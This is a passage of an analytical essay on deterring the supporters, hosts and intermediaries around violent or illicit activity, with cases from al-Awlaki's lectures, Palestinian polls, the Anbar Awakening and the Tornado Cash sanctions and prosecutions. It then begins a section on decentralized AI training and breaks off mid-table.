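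Killing a commander at least ends his own contribution, but al-Awlaki had recorded many hours of lectures in fluent, informal English, and people kept listening to them after his death. Investigators found that his work was among the materials that had influenced the brothers who bombed the Boston Marathon in 2013. The couple who killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, in 2015 and the man who killed 49 at a nightclub in Orlando, Florida, in 2016 also had links to his lectures. The Counter Extremism Project, an American advocacy group, has listed dozens of extremists in the United States and Europe with ties to him or his work, many of whom acted after he died.

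These lists are a poor measure of al-Awlaki's influence. A "tie" can mean anything from personal instructions to a lecture saved on a phone. His early recordings, on the lives of the prophets, were popular with English-speaking Muslims who had no interest in violence, so a plotter might own them without having been influenced by them. A fair test would compare plotters with equally religious people who never planned an attack. The lists do at least show that his death did not end his role as a recruiter.

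The killing also seems unlikely to have deterred anyone. Someone who uploads an old lecture in London or Toronto does not expect a drone strike, and the killing made the lecturer a martyr, which gave the lectures more prestige.

Companies that host recordings are easier to influence, because they have advertisers, lawyers and a public reputation. In May 2010 a British student, Roshonara Choudhry, stabbed a member of Parliament, Stephen Timms, who survived. She told police she had listened to more than 100 hours of al-Awlaki's lectures. After her trial that November, British and American politicians pressured YouTube, which removed some of his videos but left many others, including lectures that did not call for violence.

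YouTube later decided to remove nearly everything he had recorded. The *New York Times* reported in November 2017 that a search for his name found 18,600 videos, down from more than 70,000 a year earlier. Most of those remaining were news reports, debates about his killing or rebuttals of his views.

The removal must have made someone like Choudhry less likely to come across his sermons while browsing. It did less to stop people who already knew his name from finding them, since other websites held copies and anyone who had downloaded a lecture could repost it. The search figures cannot show whether fewer people planned attacks. The threat of bad publicity had worked on YouTube, but each new site that hosted the lectures would need persuading separately, and some had no advertisers to lose.

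## Sympathizers and public support

Recruiters and clerics speak to far more people than they recruit. Some who don't join still help, for example by hiding a wanted man for a night or telling the police they saw nothing. The number of potential helpers can be very large. *When Deterrence Backfires*, by Michael Freedman and Esteban Klor, analyzes Palestinian polls in which about 23 percent of respondents supported Hamas and almost 10 percent supported Islamic Jihad, a smaller group that also sent suicide bombers. Those percentages imply hundreds of thousands of adult supporters, in an uprising that produced 150 suicide attackers.

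Most sympathizers break no law, and the few who shelter a fugitive are hard to tell apart from their neighbors. A government that wants to frighten them usually ends up punishing a whole neighborhood with curfews, road closures or home demolitions. A threat deters people only to the extent that helping terrorists raises their own chance of punishment. A curfew punishes the family that hid the gunman and the family next door equally, so it deters neither, however harsh it is. Collective punishment gives people a reason to refrain from helping only if they can stop the gunman themselves, as a close-knit village sometimes can.

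Some analysts nevertheless think sympathizers are easier to deter than terrorists. *Deterring Terrorism*, an article in *Perspectives on Terrorism* (not Trager and Zagorcheva's paper of the same name), argues that terrorists have so many personal and political motives that almost any government response satisfies one of them. Supporters generally want only the political goal, so they should lose interest if violence doesn't bring it closer. This assumes that supporters judge violence by its results, but a man who supports Hamas because soldiers bulldozed his cousin's house may simply want revenge.

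### Threats to families and communities

Trager and Zagorcheva considered threatening terrorists' relatives or the communities they live in, which is attractive because the government doesn't have to find any terrorists. They dropped the idea in a footnote because they thought such threats would often stand "a significant chance of galvanizing support for the terrorists' cause". Some groups attack to provoke retaliation that will win moderates to their side, so threatening to retaliate hardly deters them.

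They preferred narrowly aimed action, such as Israel's response to the killing of its athletes at the 1972 Munich Olympics. Israel later assassinated two of the three surviving attackers without much harm to anyone else. (The wider Israeli campaign was less precise. In 1973 its agents shot dead a Moroccan waiter in Lillehammer, Norway, whom they had mistaken for a Palestinian commander.)

In *Deterrence, Terrorism, and American Values*, Uri Fisher accepts that threats to families could work but doubts that anyone would believe such threats from the United States. He retells a story from Doron Almog, an Israeli general, who changed the names but said it was true. In early 2003 an Israeli agent called a merchant in Gaza and told him that his son was preparing a suicide bombing. The agent warned that if the son went ahead, Israel would demolish the family's home, cut off trade with the merchant's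 company and never let the family into Israel again. The father talked his son out of it.

Unlike a curfew, Israel's call threatened a single family with penalties that depended on what the son did next, and the father was in a position to stop him. But Israel could make such a call only because it already knew about the plot.

Fisher thinks the United States would have to go further, even threatening to kill terrorists' close relatives, and that many Americans would find this repugnant. Terrorists know that, so they would discount the threat. A later episode fits his argument. In December 2015 Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate, said the United States should "take out" terrorists' families. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, said the armed forces would refuse such orders, and in March 2016 Trump promised not to order the military to break the law.

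Fisher has much less evidence that brutal threats would work if people believed them. Apart from Almog's story, he cites a report that Soviet agents freed a kidnapped diplomat in 1985 by murdering a relative of a Hezbollah official. Both cases involved pressure on one family, and neither shows how the wider public reacted.

### What Palestinians thought after demolitions

Freedman and Klor looked for that wider reaction. Klor had also worked on the study of whether demolitions reduced suicide attacks. The new study used 25 polls that Birzeit University, in the West Bank, conducted between November 2000 and December 2006, with 1,200 respondents each. Most polls included questions on which political group the respondent supported and whether negotiations with Israel should continue. On average, 29 percent supported Fatah, the main secular party, and 62 percent supported negotiations. Freedman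 and Klor counted both as moderate answers.

They then compared respondents' answers with the number of houses the Israeli army had demolished in their district in the four weeks before the poll. They adjusted for each district's usual opinions, for changes over time that affected everyone, and for respondents' age, sex and schooling, among other things. They analyzed punitive and precautionary demolitions separately. The table shows their estimates converted to percentage points per ten houses demolished, with approximate 95% ranges in parentheses.

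| Kind of demolition | Change in support for Fatah | Change in support for negotiations |
|---|---|---|
| Punitive, 2000–2005 | +3.3 (−1.3 to +7.8) | +1.4 (−3.4 to +6.3) |
| Precautionary, 2004–2005 | −0.5 (−1.1 to 0.0) | −1.0 (−1.6 to −0.3) |

Freedman and Klor found that Palestinian opinion hardened after precautionary house demolitions, and the effect was at least as large when they counted demolitions over 12 weeks instead of four. The effect was small, at about one percentage point or less for a typical variation of 13 houses. They found no clear reaction to punitive demolitions, and conclude that Palestinians distinguished between punishing people for an attack and destroying the homes of people who had done nothing.

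The evidence for that distinction is weaker than it sounds. The uncertainty ranges for punitive demolitions are wide enough to include the estimates for precautionary ones, so the polls don't show that Palestinians resented punitive demolitions any less. One version of the analysis covered only 2004 and 2005 and included both kinds of demolition together. In that version, each punitive demolition in the previous four weeks was associated with a drop of about 2.3 points in support for negotiations. The drop was statistically significant, although Freedman and Klor write that none of the punitive effects were. Over eight or 12 weeks, it was smaller and no longer significant.

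Counting everyone who didn't support Fatah as more radical is also crude, because 28 percent of respondents supported no faction. Some of them may have been tired of politics rather than drawn to violence.

To test whether harder opinions led to more killing, Freedman and Klor estimated how much precautionary demolitions had changed opinion in each district, then compared that change with the number of Israelis later killed by attackers from the district. Deaths rose between 90 and 180 days after the poll. A typical increase in precautionary demolitions was associated with 6 to 10 percent more Israelis killed by attackers from an average district within 120 days.

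This method works only if demolitions affected later deaths solely by changing public opinion. Demolitions could also have changed what armed groups were able to do, which Freedman and Klor say they cannot rule out. The calculation also rests on fewer than 100 district averages. Freedman and Klor cannot tell whether angrier people joined armed groups or only helped them more.

Indiscriminate violence does not always backfire. Jason Lyall compared Chechen villages that Russian artillery had shelled with similar villages it had not shelled, and found that shelling reduced insurgent attacks by about 24 percent over three months. Villagers may have pressed the fighters to leave, or the shelling may have hurt the fighters directly. Freedman and Klor also accept that a state can do so much damage, for example by deporting a whole population, that nobody is left to retaliate, but neither point is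 useful to a government that isn't willing to use such methods.

### Rewarding a whole population

A government can also make refraining from terrorism more attractive. In *Moving Beyond Deterrence*, Dugan and Chenoweth (2012) point out that most deterrence policies try to lower the value of terrorism and neglect the value of peaceful life. In their model, the value of peaceful life is the status quo plus any reward the government offers, weighted by the chance that it delivers. For example, the Basque separatists of ETA might find peace more acceptable if Spain gave Basques more cultural freedom, but only if they trusted Spain to keep its word.

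To test the idea, Dugan and Chenoweth used software to search 243,448 Reuters articles for Israeli actions toward Palestinians from June 1987 to December 2004. They scored each action from 1, for full concessions, to 7, for violence meant to kill. The conciliatory actions included small practical measures, such as allowing telephone lines in refugee camps. They compared all the Israeli actions month by month with 1,208 Palestinian attacks from a terrorism database. They left out 1993 because the company that first collected the attack data had lost that year's boxes.

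Israel's repressive actions were never associated with fewer attacks, and were sometimes associated with more. During the Second Intifada, attacks fell steadily as conciliatory actions increased. In the two earlier periods, a few conciliatory actions were associated with more attacks, and attacks declined only as Israel took more conciliatory actions. Militants may have been trying to wreck peace talks. Trager and Zagorcheva cite research by Andrew Kydd and Barbara Walter, who found that Palestinian extremists often attacked when peace seemed closest. According to *Laura Dugan*, a Crime and Justice Research Alliance profile that summarizes the study, the findings were strongest for actions that affected the general Palestinian population.

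Dugan and Chenoweth accounted for the effect of attacks on Israeli policy, but a truce could still distort the comparison by both reducing attacks and leading Israel to make concessions. The comparison also treats very different measures as a single category of repression, although Fallah found that arrests were associated with fewer bombings in the later part of the uprising.

Rewards for everyone, like curfews, also do not depend on what any one person does. A village that gets a new well keeps it whether or not a resident joins Hamas, so the well gives nobody a particular reason to refrain. Trager and Zagorcheva similarly argue that accommodations a government cannot hold at risk, such as releasing prisoners, may ease grievances but do not deter. Dugan and Chenoweth reply that people can lose fair treatment after an attack. But a government that took the well away would again be punishing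 the whole village.

### Whom Iraqis blamed

Civilians' reactions to killings hurt both sides in Iraq. Condra and Shapiro (2012), in *Who Takes the Blame?*, used records of when and where violence occurred there from 2004 to 2009. Insurgent attacks in an area tended to rise after the American-led coalition killed civilians and to fall after insurgents did. Their 2010 draft reports that the effect lasted less than four weeks and was strongest in districts with mixed populations and in highly urban ones.

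In *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing*, Shaver and Shapiro (2021) studied declassified records of tips to coalition forces. They found that tips fell after government forces accidentally killed civilians and rose after insurgents killed them, which supports the idea that civilians decide whom to inform on. Because people can give tips in private, informing is one of the few ways a sympathizer can change sides without the neighbors noticing.

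The finding depends on which reaction a researcher looks for. In *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq*, Condra, Felter and colleagues (2010) found that civilian casualties led to more violence in Afghanistan, though not in the short run. They linked the increase to insurgent recruitment and found no similar reaction in Iraq. An Iraqi reaction that faded within four weeks is compatible with this, but suggests that people temporarily withheld tips rather than joined the insurgency.

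Condra and Shapiro also found an exception in Sunni areas, where the insurgency had most support. Attacks there did not fall after insurgents killed civilians. In *Civilians hold both sides accountable for civilian casualties* (2014), they recommend publicizing the harm that armed groups do to the people they claim to represent. Given the finding about Sunni areas, this may be least effective among the people whose support matters most to the insurgents.

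### The Anbar Awakening

The best-known case of a population turning against insurgents took place in Anbar, a Sunni desert province west of Baghdad. Anbar was a center of the insurgency, and al-Qaeda's Iraqi branch controlled much of its capital, Ramadi, in 2006.

An earlier revolt against al-Qaeda in Ramadi had failed. Around the end of 2005, a group of sheikhs encouraged their tribesmen to join the police. In January 2006 a suicide bomber killed dozens of recruits at a glass factory, and al-Qaeda then murdered several of the sheikhs. The others gave up. Al-Qaeda had used deterrence by punishment on its own supporting population, and it worked because a sheikh who turned against the group was likely to die, while keeping quiet was much safer.

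In the summer of 2006 an American brigade under Colonel Sean MacFarland began moving from large bases into small outposts inside Ramadi. In August al-Qaeda killed a sheikh and hid his body, which prevented the prompt burial that Islamic custom requires. In September Abdul Sattar Abu Risha, a sheikh who had lost his father and brothers to al-Qaeda, announced an alliance of tribes against the group. The alliance became known as the Awakening. MacFarland let tribesmen who joined the police serve near their homes, where they could protect their families. By the summer of 2007 Ramadi was fairly quiet.

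Al-Qaeda gave the tribes a motive to revolt by killing their leaders and forcing its way into the smuggling that some of them lived on. But it had been doing so for years, and the sheikhs who rebelled in early 2006 had much the same grievances as those who succeeded later, so grievances can't explain why the second revolt survived.

American pay explains the movement's spread better than its start. The Americans began paying large numbers of local guards in 2007, usually about $300 a month, after the tribes around Ramadi had already turned against al-Qaeda in Iraq. Police salaries did help from the beginning, in a province with few other jobs.

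Protection explains the difference between the two revolts better. In an invented example, a sheikh who keeps quiet has a 0.1 chance of being killed in the next year. If he turns against al-Qaeda, his chance of being killed is 0.5 when the Americans are in distant bases and 0.15 when they have an outpost on his street. Without the outpost, he would be safer keeping quiet even if more American house raids tripled the danger of doing so. The outposts made a sheikh who already hated al-Qaeda willing to take the remaining risk. Biddle, Friedman and Shapiro also stressed protection, noting that other tribes had tried to break with al-Qaeda before the American reinforcements of 2007 and suffered for it.

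Fear of other enemies probably mattered as well. Sunni and Shia militias were fighting for Baghdad in 2006, the Sunnis were losing, and Anbar's sheikhs had reason to want American allies before a Shia-led government grew stronger. This fear and the outposts grew in the same months, so their effects can't be separated by timing. Fear of the Americans is a less plausible cause, because they had been raiding homes in Anbar since 2003 without turning the tribes.

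The Awakening also shows that a government doesn't always have to influence sympathizers one by one. Tribesmen often followed their sheikhs, so MacFarland could win over thousands of people by protecting a few dozen. Depending on so few leaders made the movement look vulnerable to assassination. In September 2007 a bomb killed Abu Risha, ten days after he met President Bush, but his brother took over and the alliance held.

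Condra and Shapiro's finding about Sunni areas is consistent with this, because they measured how attacks changed in the weeks after particular killings. The tribes' break with al-Qaeda took years and depended on tribal leaders.

The offer to the tribes proved less reliable than the protection. In October 2008 the Americans began handing responsibility for the guards to the Iraqi government, which had promised to take about a fifth of them into the security forces and find civilian work for the rest. The government was slow to do so and arrested some of the guards' leaders. In 2014 the Islamic State, the successor to al-Qaeda's Iraqi branch, captured much of Anbar. The tribes split over which side to support, and that autumn the group killed hundreds of members of the Albu Nimr, a tribe that had resisted it.

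## Tornado Cash, a software project whose roles were threatened one by one

Tornado Cash is a computer program that hides where cryptocurrency came from. Nobody can switch it off, and nobody can bargain on its behalf as the sheikhs of Anbar could with the Americans. From August 2022, the United States and the Netherlands put pressure on the people and companies around it, including its developers, its users and the firms that hosted it or passed on its payments. Few of these people had anything to do with violence, and many were using or serving the program lawfully when the threats began. Their responses are easier to study than those of al-Qaeda's donors because a public ledger records every use of the program, so researchers could measure how people behaved before and after each threat.

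### Hiding money in a crowd

Tornado Cash runs on Ethereum, a blockchain, which is a ledger of payments with identical copies on thousands of computers. Accounts are listed as strings of characters without names, but anyone who learns which account belongs to a person can see every payment it has made or received.

The program breaks this trail by pooling deposits of equal size. A user sends, say, 100 ether (ETH, Ethereum's currency) to the 100 ETH pool, along with a code computed from a secret that she keeps. Later, she asks the pool to pay 100 ETH to a new account and submits a mathematical proof that she knows the secret behind one of the deposits, without revealing which one. The new account has no ether to pay Ethereum's transaction fee, so she can use a relayer, an operator who submits the withdrawal, pays the fee and keeps a small share of the money.

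The method works only if other people are using the same pool. Suppose a thief has made 600 of the 1,000 deposits in a pool. An observer who guesses that a withdrawal is the thief's will be right 60 percent of the time. If three quarters of the other depositors leave, the observer will be right about 86 percent of the time (600 / 700). Lawful users therefore fill a role that the thief needs, whether or not they want to help him.

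*Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (Willett, 2024), a federal appeals court opinion, gives examples of lawful uses of Tornado Cash. One man used it to donate to Ukraine's war effort because he feared Russian hackers would trace the gift to him. Another started using it after someone linked his cryptocurrency to his home address. The best-known criminal users were the Lazarus Group, hackers who steal for North Korea.

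Developers including Roman Storm, Roman Semenov and Alexey Pertsev released Tornado Cash in 2019. It consists of smart contracts, which are programs stored on the blockchain that run whenever someone sends them a transaction. At first the developers could alter the pools. In 2020 they permanently gave up that power in a procedure that more than 1,100 people joined. Since then nobody has been able to change the pools, close them or block a user without changing Ethereum itself.

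The developers kept some influence over the parts of the service outside the pools. Most people reached the program through a website, and a smart contract added later kept a register of relayers. Holders of a token called TORN could vote on features like these, and those who locked up their tokens received part of the relayers' fees.

### The sanctions and the users

On August 8, 2022, OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office, added the website, 37 smart contracts and a donation account to the list it had used against al-Qaeda's financiers. This time the listing forbade Americans to use a piece of software. According to Ledger Insights' *NY Fed paper*, the government alleged that the program had been used to launder $7 billion, including at least $455 million stolen for North Korea. Prosecutors later charged Storm over about $1 billion, so the larger figure seems to include lawful deposits.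 Two days after the listing, Dutch police arrested Pertsev.

*Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff study, compared use of the Ethereum pools before and after the listing, from January 2020 to December 2023.

| Weekly average | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposits | 1,184 | 307 | −74% |
| Withdrawals | 1,093 | 341 | −69% |
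| New accounts making deposits | 297 | 70 | −76% |
| New accounts making withdrawals | 439 | 163 | −63% |

Deposits and withdrawals together fell by about 72 percent. Sanctions bind mainly Americans, so use would not have fallen to zero even if everyone bound by them had obeyed. Brownworth and colleagues could not see users' nationalities, so they measured "cooperation" rather than compliance with the law. The figures also cannot separate fear of the sanctions from the effects of Pertsev's arrest or the loss of the website in the same days.

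Studies disagree about how the listing affected the money left in the pools. Brownworth and colleagues found that the number of deposits waiting in each pool was higher on average after the listing than before, except in the 100 ETH pool, and they concluded that the program still worked as a privacy tool. Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone (2025), in *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools*, studied Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Polygon up to June 2025 and reported the opposite. They found that transactions fell by more than 90 percent on all three blockchains within a month. The Ethereum pools, which had held more than 200,000 ETH, lost over two thirds of their value within 18 months and kept shrinking.

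Their own totals do not support this. By their count, deposits into the Ethereum pools exceeded withdrawals by about 148,000 ETH as of June 2025, roughly twice what would have remained after a loss of two thirds. They also say Ethereum averaged more than 3,800 deposits a week before the sanctions, which would mean over 500,000 deposits by August 2022, but their table lists about 202,000 over the program's whole life. The New York figures fit that table much better.

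Still, the conclusion that the program remained viable is too generous. The earlier average was easy to exceed because it includes the months when the pools were filling up from nothing. Balances also stay high if frightened users leave their money in the pools. OFAC offered Americans licenses to retrieve their deposits, but anyone who did not apply still counted as part of the crowd.

The 100 ETH pool, which holds most of the money, was the slowest to recover. Deterrence by punishment would predict this, because people who move such sums have the most to lose from a sanctions case. But Brownworth and colleagues suggest that large users may have left because too few other users remained to hide among.

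Many large depositors carried on. *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* (2022) counted 487 accounts that put 47,057 ETH into the pools in the first eight weeks after the listing, an average of nearly $130,000 each. Only 75 of them had made deposits before. Some of the other 412 probably belonged to old customers rather than replacements, because opening an Ethereum account is free and people who use Tornado Cash have a reason to open new ones.

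The threat did not deter the hackers who had prompted it. The Lazarus Group was already on the sanctions list, so it faced no added penalty for using Tornado Cash, and United Nations monitors reported that North Korean hackers laundered $147.5 million through the program in March 2024. At most, the sanctions could reduce the number of other users whose transactions helped hide theirs.

Some people could not comply with the sanctions even if they wanted to, because the owner of an Ethereum account cannot refuse a payment. Soon after the listing, someone sent small sums from Tornado Cash to the accounts of celebrities, including the television host Jimmy Fallon. Willett noted that the sanctions might make such people liable without their knowledge.

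### The companies between users and the program

Companies complied fastest. As soon as OFAC announced the listing, GitHub, the Microsoft subsidiary where developers store and share code, removed the project's files and suspended the accounts of its three best-known developers. Circle, which issues a digital dollar, froze the coins at the listed addresses. Cryptocurrency exchanges blocked transfers involving the pools. According to Cristodaro and colleagues, major wallets, the programs people use to manage their accounts, disabled access or showed warnings, and companies that relay requests to the blockchain stopped relaying those meant for Tornado Cash.

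These companies risked losing their banks, lawyers and American customers, and Tornado Cash earned them almost nothing. They behaved like the banks that dropped Muslim charities, and some did more than the law required. In September 2022 the Treasury explained that people could still copy and discuss the code, as long as they did not use it for prohibited transactions. GitHub then restored the files as read-only. By then Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, had already posted a copy for his students.

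GitHub's removal of the files did not affect the pools, which run on Ethereum. The loss of the website and the wallets probably mattered much more, because few people can write their own instructions to a smart contract. Use fell steeply even on BNB Smart Chain and Polygon, which depend less on American companies. Cristodaro and colleagues suggest that this was partly because wallets apply the same restrictions on every blockchain.

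### The operators who process transactions

A withdrawal from Tornado Cash takes effect only when somebody adds it to the blockchain. On Ethereum, specialists called builders assemble pending transactions into blocks, and services called relays (unrelated to Tornado Cash's relayers) pass the blocks to a proposer, whom the network picks at random. The proposer usually chooses the block that pays best. Until September 2022, miners did most of this work, and Ethermine, the group of miners that had processed the most Tornado Cash transactions, stopped handling them after the sanctions.

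*SoK* (2022), a survey of how blocks are put together, found that three relays that claimed to obey the sanctions still passed on some blocks with forbidden transactions. When OFAC added new addresses that November, none of the relays that claimed to comply updated their filters promptly. The sanctions mainly caused a delay too short to matter to someone laundering a fortune. The median forbidden transaction took 14.93 seconds to go through, compared with 8.87 seconds for an ordinary one.

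In the study by Brownworth and colleagues, 12 builders produced about 79 percent of blocks, and several large ones regularly included Tornado Cash transactions. On August 17, 2023, a federal trial court in Texas upheld the sanctions. By the end of the month, builders responsible for 89 percent of blocks had stopped including the transactions.

Almost all the remaining transactions then went through one company, Titan Builder, which made about a tenth of Ethereum's blocks. The study's estimates imply that the share of blocks containing a Tornado Cash transaction fell only from about 1.4 to 1.2 percent, which is barely distinguishable from chance. Excluding Titan and a small builder called Faith, the share fell from about 1.1 to 0.4 percent. The threat changed most builders' behavior, but one holdout was enough to replace them because a transaction needs to enter the ledger only once.

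Brownworth and colleagues think the builders stopped because the ruling cleared up doubts about the law. The ruling didn't change the penalties, so if they are right, this is another case in which likelier punishment deterred people without being harsher. But on August 23, six days after the ruling, American prosecutors announced charges against Storm and Semenov. An arrest may frighten a builder more than a judgment about the meaning of "property", and the two events are too close together to separate their effects.

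The proposers hardly reacted. The two largest, which chose about 40 percent of blocks, kept accepting blocks that contained Tornado Cash transactions, while some others never did. *How Censorship Resistant Are Decentralized Systems?* (2025), a later Liberty Street Economics post by two of the study's researchers, stresses how little each proposer's position changed.

Blocks with Tornado Cash transactions paid fees 15 to 23 percent lower than other blocks, but this doesn't show that the large proposers' stance was a matter of principle, as the paper claims. A proposer who simply takes the best offer will accept such a block at quiet moments, when every offer is low, and lose nothing. The large proposers may have cared about resisting censorship, or they may have left their software on its default settings because nobody had threatened them in particular.

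### What the courts took away

Six users, with funding from the American exchange Coinbase, sued the Treasury. They lost in the trial court, but a federal appeals court reversed the decision in November 2024. The 1977 law that OFAC relied on lets the president block "property" in which a foreigner has an interest. Willett, writing for the court, reasoned that property must be something that can be owned, that an owner can exclude others, and that nobody can exclude anyone from the Tornado Cash pools. He added that the North Korean hackers could still withdraw their money under the sanctions.

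The trial judge had compared the pools to vending machines, which make contracts with customers without human help. According to Venable's *A Legal Whirlwind Settles* (2025), the appeals court answered that a vending machine has an owner.

The ruling removed less of the threat than its supporters had hoped. It covered only the contracts that nobody can change, so the register of relayers, for example, could still be sanctioned. The judges did not decide whether OFAC could list Tornado Cash as an organization, according to Paul Hastings' *A Whirlwind of Change*, and they did not limit criminal prosecutions.

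The Treasury did not appeal. Steptoe's *Treasury Department Delists Tornado Cash Following the Fifth Circuit's Decision* reports that the Treasury took Tornado Cash off the list on March 21, 2025, citing the "novel legal and policy issues" of using financial sanctions on evolving technology. The Treasury then argued that the lawsuit was moot. The users who had sued objected that it could list the program again, and in April the trial judge declared the listing unlawful and barred the Treasury from enforcing it. Semenov, whom the government had listed personally in 2023, stayed on the list.

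If fear of the sanctions was keeping people away, they should have come back after the delisting. Cristodaro and colleagues found no recovery in the next three months, although their abstract mentions a partial one. Three months is a short time, and people may have switched to other privacy tools or stayed away because few other users were left to hide among. Users also had reason to doubt they were safe, because Storm's trial was still to come.

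### The developers

The three developers faced different risks, largely because they lived in different places. Pertsev lived in the Netherlands, and in May 2024 a Dutch court sentenced him to five years and four months in prison for money laundering. He appealed, and in February 2025 judges released him under electronic monitoring so he could prepare his appeal. Semenov, a Russian, has not appeared in an American court. Storm lived in Washington State, where federal agents arrested him in August 2023.

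Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm* sets out the three charges against Storm. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted him of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business, which carries up to five years in prison. The jurors could not agree on conspiracy to launder money or conspiracy to evade sanctions, each of which carries up to 20 years. Before the trial, prosecutors had dropped the licensing part of the charge that led to his conviction and accused him instead of conspiring to transmit money that he knew came from crime.

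Storm asked the judge, Katherine Polk Failla, to overturn the conviction for lack of evidence, and she heard arguments in April 2026. Prosecutors wanted to retry the other two charges in October 2026, but CVJ.CH's *Tornado Cash* reports that she moved the trial to April 26, 2027, and had not yet ruled on Storm's request for acquittal. Storm is free on $2 million bail.

Prosecutors accuse Storm of continuing to maintain and profit from a service he knew thieves were using, not simply of writing a program. In 2022 the Lazarus Group stole more than $600 million from Ronin, a blockchain built for an online game, and sent much of it through the pools. The developers responded by blocking sanctioned accounts on their website, but the thieves could still use the pools directly. The Dutch judges took a similar view of Pertsev, holding that the program did nothing to hinder money launderers and that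 its makers had chosen to build it that way.

Storm's defenders say the government is punishing him for publishing software. His lawyers argue that Tornado Cash is a legal tool that ordinary people use, and that maintaining it does not make him an accomplice of the criminals who also use it. Protos' *Judge can't decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted* quotes Patrick Wilson of the Solana Policy Institute, an industry group, who fears that once enough criminals use such a tool, "even otherwise lawful activity can be recast as illegitimate." The defense also cites a unanimous Supreme Court copyright decision from March 2026, which held that an internet provider is not liable merely for knowing that its customers infringe copyright. The provider must intend the infringement, for example by encouraging it or tailoring its service to it.

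Older cases were simpler because the operator held the money. Roman Sterlingov, who ran a mixing service called Bitcoin Fog, took custody of his customers' coins and could have turned any customer away, whereas Storm could not turn anyone away from the Tornado Cash pools. A federal appeals court has upheld Sterlingov's conviction, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*.

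He did have some control over the website, which is the weakest point in his defense. If use fell by 72 percent after the website and other easy routes disappeared, closing the site in the spring of 2022 would probably have left the thieves fewer users to hide among. But it would also have cut off lawful users, and others could have put up copies, since the developers had published the website's code. Failing to close a website is very different from conspiring with North Korea, and the jurors' disagreement over the more serious charges is understandable.

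The arrests did not stop the program, because the developers had made themselves unnecessary in 2020. A threat could have worked only before then, when they could still change or close the pools. A threat might come in time for the next developer, but the two court cases create conflicting incentives. Under the appeals court's ruling, giving up control protects the code from sanctions because nobody owns it, but Storm's conviction suggests that it does not protect a developer who gives up control of the core and keeps maintaining the rest.

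The Justice Department has also made it hard for developers to tell what they should refrain from doing. In April 2025 it told prosecutors to stop pursuing mixing services for what their users do, and that August a senior official said that writing code without ill intent is not a crime. But the department is seeking to try Storm again.

### The investors

People who had put money into the project lost some of it within days of the listing, as the total value of TORN tokens fell 60 percent from about $40 million the day before. During Storm's trial in July 2025, prosecutors said in court that they were considering charges against people at Dragonfly, a venture capital firm that had invested in the developers' company in 2020. The firm answered that it had done nothing wrong and would defend itself. No charges have become public since.

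The remark came too late to deter that investment, which the firm had made five years earlier, before the program was notorious. It could still make other investors wary of privacy software, though nobody seems to have measured whether it did. Investors, unlike the code, also have a physical location. At the April 2026 hearing, prosecutors justified holding the trial in New York partly on the ground that some of the project's investors were based there.

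One prosecutor at the same hearing implied that anyone whose money had mixed with criminal money in the pools might also be liable. Taken literally, that would include the man who gave to Ukraine. A threat that broad gives past users no reason to stop, just as relentlessly pursuing past donors gives them no reason to stop.

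## Who does what in a decentralized AI project

Training an AI model over the internet requires a team to manage the run until it ends, whereas Tornado Cash could run without its developers. Somebody has to raise money, write the code, lend the processors, check the results the lenders return and store the finished model. In the largest recent runs, outsiders did much of the computing, while one small company wrote the code and set the rules.

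### Why training happened in one building

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, used to predict what comes next in a text. Training begins with random weights. The computer reads a batch of text, predicts each next word, measures the error and works out whether raising or lowering each weight would have reduced it. It then adjusts all the weights slightly and reads the next batch. Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion weights that Pluralis Research trained in 2026, went through this cycle 60,000 times.

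No single chip can train a large model quickly enough, so developers use many graphics processors (GPUs). They usually give each group of GPUs a copy of the model and different text to train on. After every step, the groups average their corrections so that the copies stay identical. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that the chips have to update each other several times a second.

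Ordinary internet connections are far too slow for this. Pluralis Research's *Decentralized Training Looms* puts them at roughly 100 to 1,000 times slower than the links inside a data center. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives the example of a 671-billion-weight model and a household upload speed of 60 megabits a second. One exchange of corrections would take about eight days, and the 235,000 exchanges in a full training run would take 5,000 years.

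Machines also break down. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs. A company can replace a faulty chip in its own building and restart, but it can't do that with a stranger's computer.

Large training runs have taken place in a few big data centers, which governments can easily find. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes two ways this is changing. Large companies may spread a run across several of their own sites, and communities may train models together over the internet. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* illustrates the company version with a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites. That run would still have one owner, so only the community version resembles a network of people in separate roles.

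### Exchanging less, and less often

The main technique is to let each machine train alone for a while before it exchanges updates with the others. In a 2023 method called DiLoCo, machines could train for up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality.

Developers also shrink what the machines send. The company Covenant AI did this when training Covenant-72B, a model of 72 billion weights. The paper *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that each participant trained alone for 30 steps, then sent only the 64 largest changes out of every 4,096. Each change took 14 bits, 2 for a rough value and 12 for its position in the list, whereas an uncompressed number takes 32. A block of 4,096 changes therefore took 896 bits instead of 131,072, about 146 times fewer. Because the machines also exchanged changes only once every 30 steps, total traffic fell more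 than 4,000-fold. Each machine added its unsent changes to its next round, so they were delayed rather than lost.

In this method every participant needs enough memory to hold the whole model. Pluralis instead cut its model into seven consecutive parts, each small enough to fit on a single gaming card. The machines passed intermediate results, compressed 100-fold, from one part to the next. Machines working on the same part averaged 5 percent of their weights with each other every 20 steps.

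These shortcuts reduce efficiency somewhat. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Agora* that the Pluralis run processed 63 percent as much text per unit of computing capacity as a comparable data center would. Epoch AI calculates that spreading a run over 10,000 machines with DiLoCo might require six times as much computing for the same result.

### Four models trained over the internet

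The table compares four runs done over the internet. A token is a word or part of a word, and an operation is a single addition or multiplication. The operation counts for Consilience and Covenant-72B use the common approximation of six operations per weight per token. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, so random guessing scores about 25 percent.

| Model | Weights | Tokens of text | Who could lend processors | Operations | MMLU score |
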